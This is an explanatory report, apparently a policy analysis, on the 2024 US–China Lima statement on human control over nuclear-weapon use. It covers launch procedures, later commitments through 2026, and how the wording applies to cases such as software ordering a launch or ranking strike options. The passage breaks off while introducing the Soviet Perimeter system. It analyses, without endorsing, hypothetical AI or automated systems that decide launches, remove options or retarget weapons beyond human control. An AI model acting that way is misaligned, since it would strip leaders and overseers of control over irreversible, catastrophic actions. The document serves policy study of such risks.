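# The 2024 US–China statement on human control over nuclear-weapon use, and what it would take to verify it

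## The Lima statement and how a nuclear launch is decided

In the Lima statement, the United States and China affirmed in one sentence that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made the statement at a meeting in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, held alongside the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). It is not a treaty, and the presidents signed no joint text. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout. The sentence appears in both readouts, without definitions or any provision for inspections or penalties.

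The statement is part of a wider debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command. Armed forces have long used computers to detect missiles and relay orders, and more capable software could take on work that officers now do, such as judging whether a warning is real or proposing a response. Biden and Xi stated that one part of this process, the decision to use nuclear weapons, should stay under human control. How much the statement guarantees depends on its wording and on how a launch would come about.

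### The meeting and the text

The meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), and was Biden's last with Xi before Donald Trump took office in January 2025. They met at Xi's hotel because the two sides took turns hosting and Biden had hosted Xi in Woodside, California, a year earlier.

In the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, and readers infer the connection from the surrounding text. Just before it, the leaders agree that they must address the risks of AI systems, make AI safer and cooperate internationally so that everyone benefits. Just after it, they stress that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner."

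China's first English text, the formal readout, differs slightly from the American one. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, where the American text has "affirmed". The readout includes the line about international cooperation on AI but omits the lines about AI risks and military AI. A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson issued a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which has "affirmed" and includes both missing points in wording close to the American text. The omissions in the readout therefore don't mean that Beijing declined to endorse those points.

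Han and Yang reported the Chinese-language version for the state news agency Xinhua. The natural translation of its clause, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, is that the two sides "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons", which matches the ministry's English version. Grammatically, it could also mean that they should maintain *the decision that humans control* nuclear use, which would refer to an existing policy. Probably nobody in Lima intended a difference. But a treaty would normally state which language versions are authentic, and the two separately published readouts have no such rule.

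### How Sullivan explained it

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters in Lima the same day. According to the White House transcript, he called the sentence an agreement and said it was the first time the United States and China had made this statement. The United States already had a national policy of keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, so the new element was China's joining it.

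When a reporter asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a long-term risk in having two nuclear powers with advanced AI that could not reach a common understanding on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a straightforward principle to start with. He classed the Lima statement as nuclear risk reduction, which he described as practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

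Sullivan predicted no further steps and left it to Beijing to decide whether to take any. When a reporter pressed him on whether China had changed its position, he said only that the two sides had not reached this agreement at Woodside but now had. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry the agreement out, he replied, "No, obviously not." These limits are more telling than the rest of the briefing because Sullivan had every reason to present the meeting as a success. He described no mechanism for putting the principle into practice.

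### From warning to launch in the United States

A leader's decision to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a long chain of human and machine activity called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It includes the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that it has about 250 separate ground, air and space systems, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

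Two competing requirements shape its design. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes them as the "always/never" rule. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use (positive control), and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order (negative control). A safeguard that slows an unauthorised launch can also slow an authorised one.

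The chain begins with detection. Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign of an attack by picking up the heat of a missile's engine. Large radars would then track the missile in flight. Those in Alaska, Greenland and Britain watch the polar routes that missiles from Russia would take. These sensors and the software that classifies their data make up the early-warning system.

The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the data. The United States requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar, to support the warning, an approach it calls dual phenomenology. The principles must differ because sunlight reflecting off a cloud, for example, might fool an infrared sensor but should not fool a radar at the same moment.

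Officers and leaders then confer in a series of secure conference calls, which Hays says escalates as the evidence becomes stronger. They assess the warning data in the first call, coordinate the response in a missile attack conference, and oversee the sending of orders in a final call. The participants include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. The process can stop early, as it did in 1979, when an error with a training tape at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, produced a false warning of a Soviet attack. Officers held the first conference but did not move on to the second.

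The president alone decides whether to use US nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, has written that members of the military must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. A military aide stays close to the president with the "football", a briefcase that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM for another.

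A missile from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that. Detection, assessment and transmission would use some of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have fewer than ten minutes to take in the information and choose. This pressure comes mainly from one option, launch under attack, which means ordering a launch after warning of incoming missiles and before they land. (Hays calls that "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.) A president could also wait, because bombers can take off early and submarines might survive a strike. If the United States used nuclear weapons first, which its policy does not rule out, there might be no incoming missile to limit the time for a decision.

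Analysts disagree about whether to keep the option of launching so quickly. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president doesn't have to use the option, that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both fast and slow responses strengthens deterrence. Their case relies on the president's freedom to doubt the warning, which helps less if the information arrives late or in a form he cannot question.

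Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon must authenticate the order, which means confirming that it came from the president. The president does this by giving identifying codes from a card known as the "biscuit". Authentication does not assess whether the order is wise.

The Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM then turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and transmit it over several routes at once. Submarines receive it without surfacing because aircraft trailing long antennas send it by very-low-frequency signals, which can pass through seawater.

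The crews who carry out the order compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and at least two people must independently confirm and act. Missile crews use dual-key systems. Most US weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, which prevent arming without the right code. Commanders can recall a bomber after take-off, but they cannot disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

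### What outsiders know of the Chinese system

China has published far less. In April 2026 it submitted a national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes a five-sentence passage on command from that report. According to the passage, command is "highly centralized", and the forces carry out the orders of the Central Military Commission. They keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, raise it on the commission's order under nuclear threat, and strike back if China suffers a nuclear attack.

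The commission, which Xi chairs, is China's top military body and the means by which the Communist Party controls the armed forces. The passage names the commission but not its chairman, so it leaves unclear whether Xi could order a launch alone or would need the commission's agreement. Recent purges have made the difference between the two smaller. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that the removal of Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 28 August 2026 left two active members, including Xi, on a body that once had seven. Key military posts were still vacant in late September, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

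China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances, and its command system developed around that policy. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* traces the system's priorities to 1967: strict central control and the ability to absorb a nuclear attack before responding. When strict control conflicted with the survival of the missile force, Chinese leaders chose control. The no-first-use pledge may not be absolute. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons struck China's nuclear forces, but they find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

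Keeping warheads apart from their launchers has reinforced this control. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads and believe that nearly all of them are stored this way, many at a central site in the Qinling mountains. Special units would have to move them to the missile brigades by road or rail. Outside analysts have reconstructed six stages of alert: everyday readiness, three levels of preparation, a preparatory order that sets the timing, and the commission's formal order to launch. With warheads in storage, a launch takes longer and requires many people to cooperate, so a faulty computer could hardly cause one by itself.

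China has built about 350 new missile silos, and the US Department of Defense assesses that it is moving towards what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", a launch before the enemy's missiles land. The department counted roughly five Chinese early-warning satellites in early 2025 and says that China's missile force practises such launches. In a drill in November 2021, a commander whose battalion had five minutes before a simulated strike ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation, though Chinese accounts did not specify whether the unit was nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues argue more cautiously that the silos and satellites could serve to disperse and protect the force in a crisis, and that they do not prove a formal change of posture. If the Pentagon is right, Chinese leaders would face the same pressure to decide within minutes that American presidents have faced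 for decades.

They might also face it with weaker checks on the warning. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, doubt that China requires two physically distinct sensors to agree before a launch. China has the satellites and radars to do so, but its military researchers have concentrated on fusion, in which software merges readings from many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion is faster and copes better when one sensor fails, but it can hide which sensor detected what, leaving an officer unable to tell whether radar and satellite independently agree. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to sort real alarms from false ones and so give leaders more time. Richter and Tom draw these conclusions largely from technical papers and military writings, which show what interests researchers much better than what the armed forces have installed,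 and they acknowledge that confidence cannot be high. They think automated retaliation is unlikely. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's own newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a warning against it.

### Where software could enter, and what "human control" might mean

Software at any of these steps can inform people, recommend a course of action, or act without them. The table gives examples of what is conceivable at each step of the American sequence; it is not a list of systems in service. Hays discusses several of these examples, including sorting false alarms, modelling an adversary's reactions and automatically rerouting communications.

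| Step | Inform | Recommend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Separate missile heat from sunlight or debris | Flag an object for closer study | Redirect sensors |
| Assessment | Combine satellite and radar data | Propose a verdict: attack or false alarm | Raise the alert level |
| Conference | Summarise the situation, forecast enemy reactions | Rank the response options | Remove options before the leader sees them |
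| Decision | Display the time remaining | Urge one option | Choose to launch |
| Authentication | Report a suspicious code | Advise a second check | Accept or reject the order |
| Transmission | Show which links are jammed | Suggest another route | Reroute the message |
| Execution | Report the state of each weapon | Advise on launch sequence | Unlock and fire |

Some of this automation is decades old. The missile-warning radars that the United States began building in 1957 already used automated signal processing, because unaided operators could not pick missiles out of the clutter. A rule against all software in the chain would have been out of date even then. The entries under "act" also differ in seriousness. Software that reroutes a message around a jammed link carries out a person's decision, whereas software that chooses to launch replaces that decision.

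Decision support usually means software that summarises information, forecasts outcomes or recommends options to a human who decides. It covers most of the first two columns. Hays thinks it could make warning data clearer, which could leave time for more people to confer. He also sees dangers, including false alarms that spread through linked systems, reasoning that nobody can inspect, and speed that removes intentional pauses. For example, the electronic locks on the weapons deliberately slow the process to give people a last chance to intervene, and a program built for speed would treat that delay as a defect.

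A human is in the loop when a step cannot proceed until a person acts. The phrase applies to a particular step, so a system can have a human in the loop for some steps and not others. Two officers turning keys in a silo are humans in the loop for execution, even if a machine generated the order they are obeying. Richter and Tom say Biden and Xi affirmed a "human-in-the-loop", but the phrase does not appear in any of the published texts from Lima. "Human control" is looser. It might require only that a president presses the last button, or also that he has the time, information and freedom to refuse what a machine suggests. Many writers call the stricter standard "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition.

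Whichever meaning the parties adopt, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Verification means gathering and assessing evidence, by agreed methods, that a party is keeping a commitment. This is difficult even for objects as large as missiles. Kristensen and colleagues could count China's new silos on commercial satellite images and saw camouflage covers over more than 30 of them. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, but the researchers found no sign of widespread loading in the images. Satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program decided that a radar track was an attack.

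## Which commitments have been made, 2022 to 2026

Anyone checking a promise needs to know its exact wording, which governments made it and whether it still appears to hold. Governments have issued about a dozen relevant texts since 2022, none of them a treaty. Their wording differs, and the United States has promised more in its own policy than in anything it has agreed with China.

The Lima sentence is still the only wording on human control of nuclear weapons that appears in both the US and Chinese governments' published accounts. Officials described broader understandings on AI after the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026, but their accounts differ and do not mention nuclear weapons.

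| Date | Text | Who stands behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Working paper on nuclear responsibility | US, UK, France | Political commitment |
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | US | National policy |
| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint for Action | More than 60 states, not China | Non-binding declaration |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | US, China | Matching sentence in two readouts |
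| December 2024 | Defense authorization act, section 1638 | US | Law, worded as a statement of policy |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | China | National policy |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Majority of the General Assembly | Recommendation |
| April–May 2026 | Reports to the treaty review | US, Russia, France | Separate national statements |
| September 2026 | Washington summit readouts | Human-control line on the Chinese side | Two differing summaries |
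| November 2026 | Bessent's account of Shenzhen | A US cabinet member | Remarks in a television interview |

### The Western wording of 2022

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, recommended that key states affirm a common policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons." It also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China about AI's effect on crises. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects official positions that show what governments did next.

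Britain made the first commitment in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, promising that, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times." Two months later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, which its members review about every five years, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: those three, Russia and China. In the paper, the three governments committed to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment."

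Several later texts copy this sentence. The word "informing" extends the promise to work before the decision, such as assessing a warning and briefing the president, and "executing" extends it to work afterward, such as sending the order. The promise covers only "critical" actions, but the three governments did not list them, so each can draw up its own list.

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that the three governments' working paper also endorsed procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis." That passage does not mention AI, but it matters for human control because a president who has to act on a machine's assessment within two minutes may be in control only in name.

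The working paper commits its three sponsors politically. The conference never adopted it, and Russia blocked agreement on a final document that year.

In October 2022 the Biden administration made much the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy that a later administration can replace without anyone else's approval. It pledged to keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Adding decisions to stop was useful because a war that machines could prolong would also be partly outside human control.

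The United States then tried to bring in more countries. In February 2023 it published a preliminary version of a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which other states could endorse and which included the language on human control of nuclear decisions. It removed that language before the formal launch in November because its consultations with allies suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion".

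### From the American appeal to Lima

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States had made a clear commitment to human control of nuclear weapons and that Britain and France had done the same. He said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May for their first government talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to at Woodside. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their access to technology. The talks produced no joint commitment. In July, China broke off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

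The Seoul summit, the second on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), ended with a non-binding Blueprint for Action. The blueprint repeats the sentence from the 2022 working paper and calls human control and involvement "especially crucial". More than 60 countries endorsed it, including four with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

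The Seoul summit took place on 9 and 10 September 2024, not in November as the SIPRI paper says. China therefore did not accept the longer sentence about two months before Xi accepted a shorter one in Lima, which covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and leaves out informing and executing that decision.

Beijing may have objected to the wider scope, but the evidence for this is thin. The blueprint covers military AI in general, so China could have stayed out for reasons unrelated to the sentence on nuclear weapons. Either way, an American who wanted to hold China to human control over early warning, for example, could not cite the Seoul blueprint or the 2022 working paper, because China joined neither. He would have to argue that the word "decision" in the Lima statement includes the warning on which a leader decides.

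The United States has promised its public and the other NPT members that people will stay involved in informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons, while its understanding with China mentions only the decision itself. China could reasonably cite the broader pledge when discussing US systems, but the United States made that pledge unilaterally.

### Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

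Russia has endorsed human control in principle but resisted most attempts to specify it. It set out its position in comments on resolution 79/239, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The resolution covers military AI in general and draws on the Seoul outcome. In the unofficial machine translation that the Arms Control Association uses, Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and says the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force.

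In the same comments, Russia opposed writing several popular terms into international agreements, including "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". It argued that international law does not clearly define them. That is a fair description of the law, but the argument also suits a government that wants to keep its options open. States could answer the objection by negotiating definitions. If they instead avoid every undefined term, they can only make statements as general as the Lima statement.

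Russia gave a more specific assurance in its report to the 2026 NPT review conference. It wrote that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and mentioned strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. The assurance describes what Russia says it already does and makes no commitment to another state.

Among nuclear-armed states outside the five NPT powers, Pakistan has made the strongest commitments. It endorsed the Seoul blueprint, told the UN that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Russia wants to keep the term "meaningful human control" out of agreements. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under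 human control." The Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement from Israel or North Korea.

It describes the overall result as a "broad but loose consensus". It also finds that the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the main ones are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

### What survived the change of administration

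The Lima statement was an understanding between two presidents, and one of them, Biden, left office nine weeks later. US policy on human control also has some support from Congress. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that work on AI should not weaken the rule requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only text in the sequence with the force of statute, but it gives China no rights and its wording is limited. Congress wrote "should not" rather than "must not", and the quoted clause concerns carrying out a decision the president has already made.

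China returned to the subject in November 2025, in a white paper on arms control that called it essential for people to bear final responsibility and keep control of every weapons system concerned, as a guard against unauthorised actions. The passage covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima statement and does not single out nuclear ones. It also focuses on a somewhat different danger, since unauthorised action is the main concern in a centralised command system but does not include a launch that a leader authorises because software misread a radar track.

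The following month the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. Both governments affirmed the principle of human control in their own words a few months later, so their votes were not a rejection of it. The votes suggest that the two largest nuclear powers prefer statements they draft themselves to standards that other states help to write. The resolution would not have bound them anyway, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

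The NPT members next met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired on 5 February. The conference ended without consensus, as the previous one had, so it added no collective commitment on human control. It left only the reports that governments submitted individually.

The American report is the second Trump administration's clearest statement on the subject. In it, the United States commits to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and in substance it is one, since the administration chose to keep a Biden-era formula.

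The new sentence omits the phrase "all actions critical to". Under the 2022 version, a human had to be involved in each critical action, so one could at least ask which actions those were. Under the 2026 version, a human has to be involved in informing and executing as a whole. One officer somewhere in the warning process might satisfy that, even if software did everything else. The change may be only editorial, but it makes the promise harder to test.

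France's report refers to the 2022 commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. The 2022 working paper is more current than its age might suggest, because one sponsor has cited it and another has repeated most of its content.

Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, also addressed wider talks at the conference. He said on 29 April that Washington had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" on first steps, including transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomatic sources told Davenport's publication, *Arms Control Today*, that they could not confirm that any written proposal had been delivered. Yeaw's list, as Davenport reports it, does not include AI.

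### Beijing and Washington, May and September 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization" and that he had received a very positive response, but he did not want to say that anyone had committed. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced in his statement on the visit that the presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that covers politics and trade as much as weapons. He did not mention nuclear arms control. The White House adopted the phrase two days later.

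Trump said he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on AI guardrails. When a reporter asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Neither remark adds to the Lima statement.

Xi's state visit to Washington in late September led to further announcements on AI. On the 24th, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same. He did not expect any move towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Two days later, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to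 establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes both as points of consensus.

The two readouts differ on human control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes the line "AI must be kept under human control" from the Chinese readout, and the dialogue and the incident channel from the American one. She sees a resemblance between the Chinese line and the Lima statement. The two are similar, but in Lima the presidents spoke about who decides to use nuclear weapons, while the September line is about keeping AI itself under control, which could equally refer to a chatbot, a power grid or a drone.

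The American and Chinese accounts use different names for the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Xinhua kept "AI" in its report of the agreement. The Trump administration uses SI to mean all AI, although many readers would take it to mean only systems that outperform people at nearly everything. If a text restricted "SI" without defining it, the two sides could disagree about whether an ordinary warning algorithm counted.

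Lonergan notes that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding. American support was uncertain from the start. On 29 September, three days after the announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

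### Shenzhen, and an agreement only one side has described

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, and American officials gave two accounts of what the two leaders had agreed about AI.

Trump told NBC that day that he and Xi shared a strong interest in SI and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) carries these remarks and also quotes him opposing strong regulation of SI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) accordingly presented the two leaders as taking contrasting approaches. Trump did not mention weapons in the passages BigGo Finance quotes.

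The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was much more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

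If Bessent described it accurately, the agreement is much broader than the Lima statement because it would also apply to conventional attacks. He did not name nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is clearly a major military action. The agreement would also require a weaker human role, since a person can be "involved" in a decision by watching a screen, while "control" implies the ability to determine the outcome. Bessent's phrases also differ in scope. He spoke of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions, and an artillery unit's choice of target might fall under the first but not the second.

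The official Chinese account does not confirm what he said. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries improve communication to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." The account presents this as Xi's remark, but states that both sides agreed on an action plan for their "relationship of strategic stability". The account contains nothing about AI in military operations.

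An omission in a same-day Chinese text is weak evidence by itself, because after the Lima meeting the fuller account that supplied the missing points came out some hours later. Bessent was also well placed to know what was agreed, because he had travelled to Shenzhen and, in September, had discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng before Xi's visit. However, the White House had already claimed agreements on Iran and North Korea after the Beijing summit that Chinese statements did not affirm. Bessent's interview is the only known public source for the military agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

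Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, and this one does address nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In its last point, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration is firmer in form than the parallel readouts from Lima because it is a single text in all three leaders' names. But it does not mention AI or human control, even though all three governments had separately endorsed human control. The promised dialogue could take up human control, which would bring Russia into a discussion that has so far been mainly between the United States and China.

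Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. If both governments included Bessent's sentence in their readouts, it would have the same standing as the Lima statement.

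## What the wording covers and what it leaves out

Because there is no newer shared text, any argument about whether Washington or Beijing is keeping its word has to start from the Lima wording, in which the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Read narrowly, this rules out only a machine that launches by itself, while a broader reading also rules out some software that only advises.

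### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The Lima sentence affirms a need for human control, which is a statement of belief about what is necessary. It doesn't specify who has to maintain that control, or over whose weapons, whereas a treaty clause would name the parties and set out what each must do. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, comes closer to a treaty clause. In it, the three governments make a promise about their own conduct, "we will maintain human control and involvement", although the promise is still political. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the Lima sentence among the "common understandings" reached at the meeting, which makes it more than an opinion that the two presidents happened to share. If either government automated its launch decision, the other could fairly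 accuse it of going back on its stated position, but not of breaking a legal obligation.

"Maintain" assumes that both countries already had human control in November 2024, so neither has to change anything, and whatever each had in service then presumably counts as acceptable. This probably made the sentence easier to agree on, because neither side had to describe its system. It also makes a decline in human control hard to detect, because neither side has declared its starting point. A modest strength of the word is that it has no end date. By contrast, the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, has called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical" because the technology needs more study, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. That reason could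 stop applying after more study, whereas Biden and Xi attached no such condition.

"Human control" doesn't specify which human. Britain promised "human political control" in 2022, but control by a general or a lieutenant would satisfy the Lima wording. The wording also doesn't specify how much control is required. The Arms Control Association distinguishes a human in the loop from one "on the loop", who can stop a weapon but doesn't have to approve its use. A system that counted down and fired unless an officer cancelled would have a human on the loop, and a government could call that human control. The word "maintain" is the best argument against that reading. A US launch now requires people to act, so a system that launched unless they objected would reduce the control that existed in 2024.

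The sentence also does not mention AI. Sullivan said it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). A short English report, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), uses the phrase "human control, instead of AI". Both support treating the sentence as an AI commitment. But the literal wording is usefully broader because it applies to any machine, so a government could not excuse its launch software by arguing that it was too simple to count as AI. For example, a timer wired to a seismometer would take the decision away from people just as a neural network would.

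"The decision to use" is singular, which suggests a single moment of choice, but in practice many people narrow the options beforehand. Su and colleagues describe how US commanders nominate, vet and select targets for nuclear weapons and how the secretary of defense approves the plans before a president chooses among them. "The decision" could mean only the president's order, or it could also include the earlier choices that determine what he can order. Neither reading clearly covers raising the alert level, moving warheads to their missiles or delegating launch authority, though each of these can bring a launch closer. Control over a decision should also include the power to decide against use, so software that ignored a cancellation would be as much a problem as software that issued a launch order.

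The 2022 wording avoids part of this problem because it also covers actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision, but governments have not yet said which actions those are.

### Seven cases

The table applies both texts to seven cases, some real and some hypothetical. The entries are interpretations, because the governments have agreed on none.

| Case | Lima: allowed if | Lima: barred if | 2022 wording |
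|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders a launch | Setting the launch conditions in advance counts as the decision | A person must decide at the time | Barred, unless setting the conditions counts as involvement in every critical step |
| Perimeter, the Soviet back-up launch system | Its bunker crew can refuse, or the leaders' earlier activation counts as the decision | The crew merely carries out a machine's order | Allowed if people confirm the attack and can refuse to launch; barred if sensors alone establish it |
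| AI classifies a radar track as an attack | The decision is only the leader's order | The decision includes the finding behind it | Allowed if an officer can check the finding; barred if software alone declares an attack |
| AI ranks strike options | The leader can choose any option, or none | The ranking in effect makes the choice | Allowed if people prepare and review the options; barred if software alone does |
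| AI retargets a missile after a human order | The decision is only whether to use the weapon | The decision includes the target | Allowed for course corrections; barred for a new target that nobody approved |
| Uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicle | A person orders the attack and the vehicle carries it out | The vehicle chooses whether, when or what to attack | Allowed if people make those choices; barred if the vehicle makes any of them |
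| Conventional AI-run attack on the other side's command network | Each state answers only for its own nuclear decisions | Each state must also leave the other's leaders in control | Allowed if "sovereign decisions" means a state's own; barred if it includes the other side's |

The Lima sentence is clearest on software that orders a launch, the case people usually have in mind. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow this scenario, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. The remaining loophole is a decision made in advance. A leader might switch on a program with instructions to launch if it detects nuclear explosions on home soil, and a lawyer could argue that the leader had already decided. But the leader has chosen only a rule. The software determines whether the facts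 fit it, and a false alarm is a mistake about those facts. The sentence is therefore better read as ruling out such a program, although the text does not require this reading.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Russia is not a party to the Lima statement, so Perimeter serves here only as an example for testing what the wording covers.

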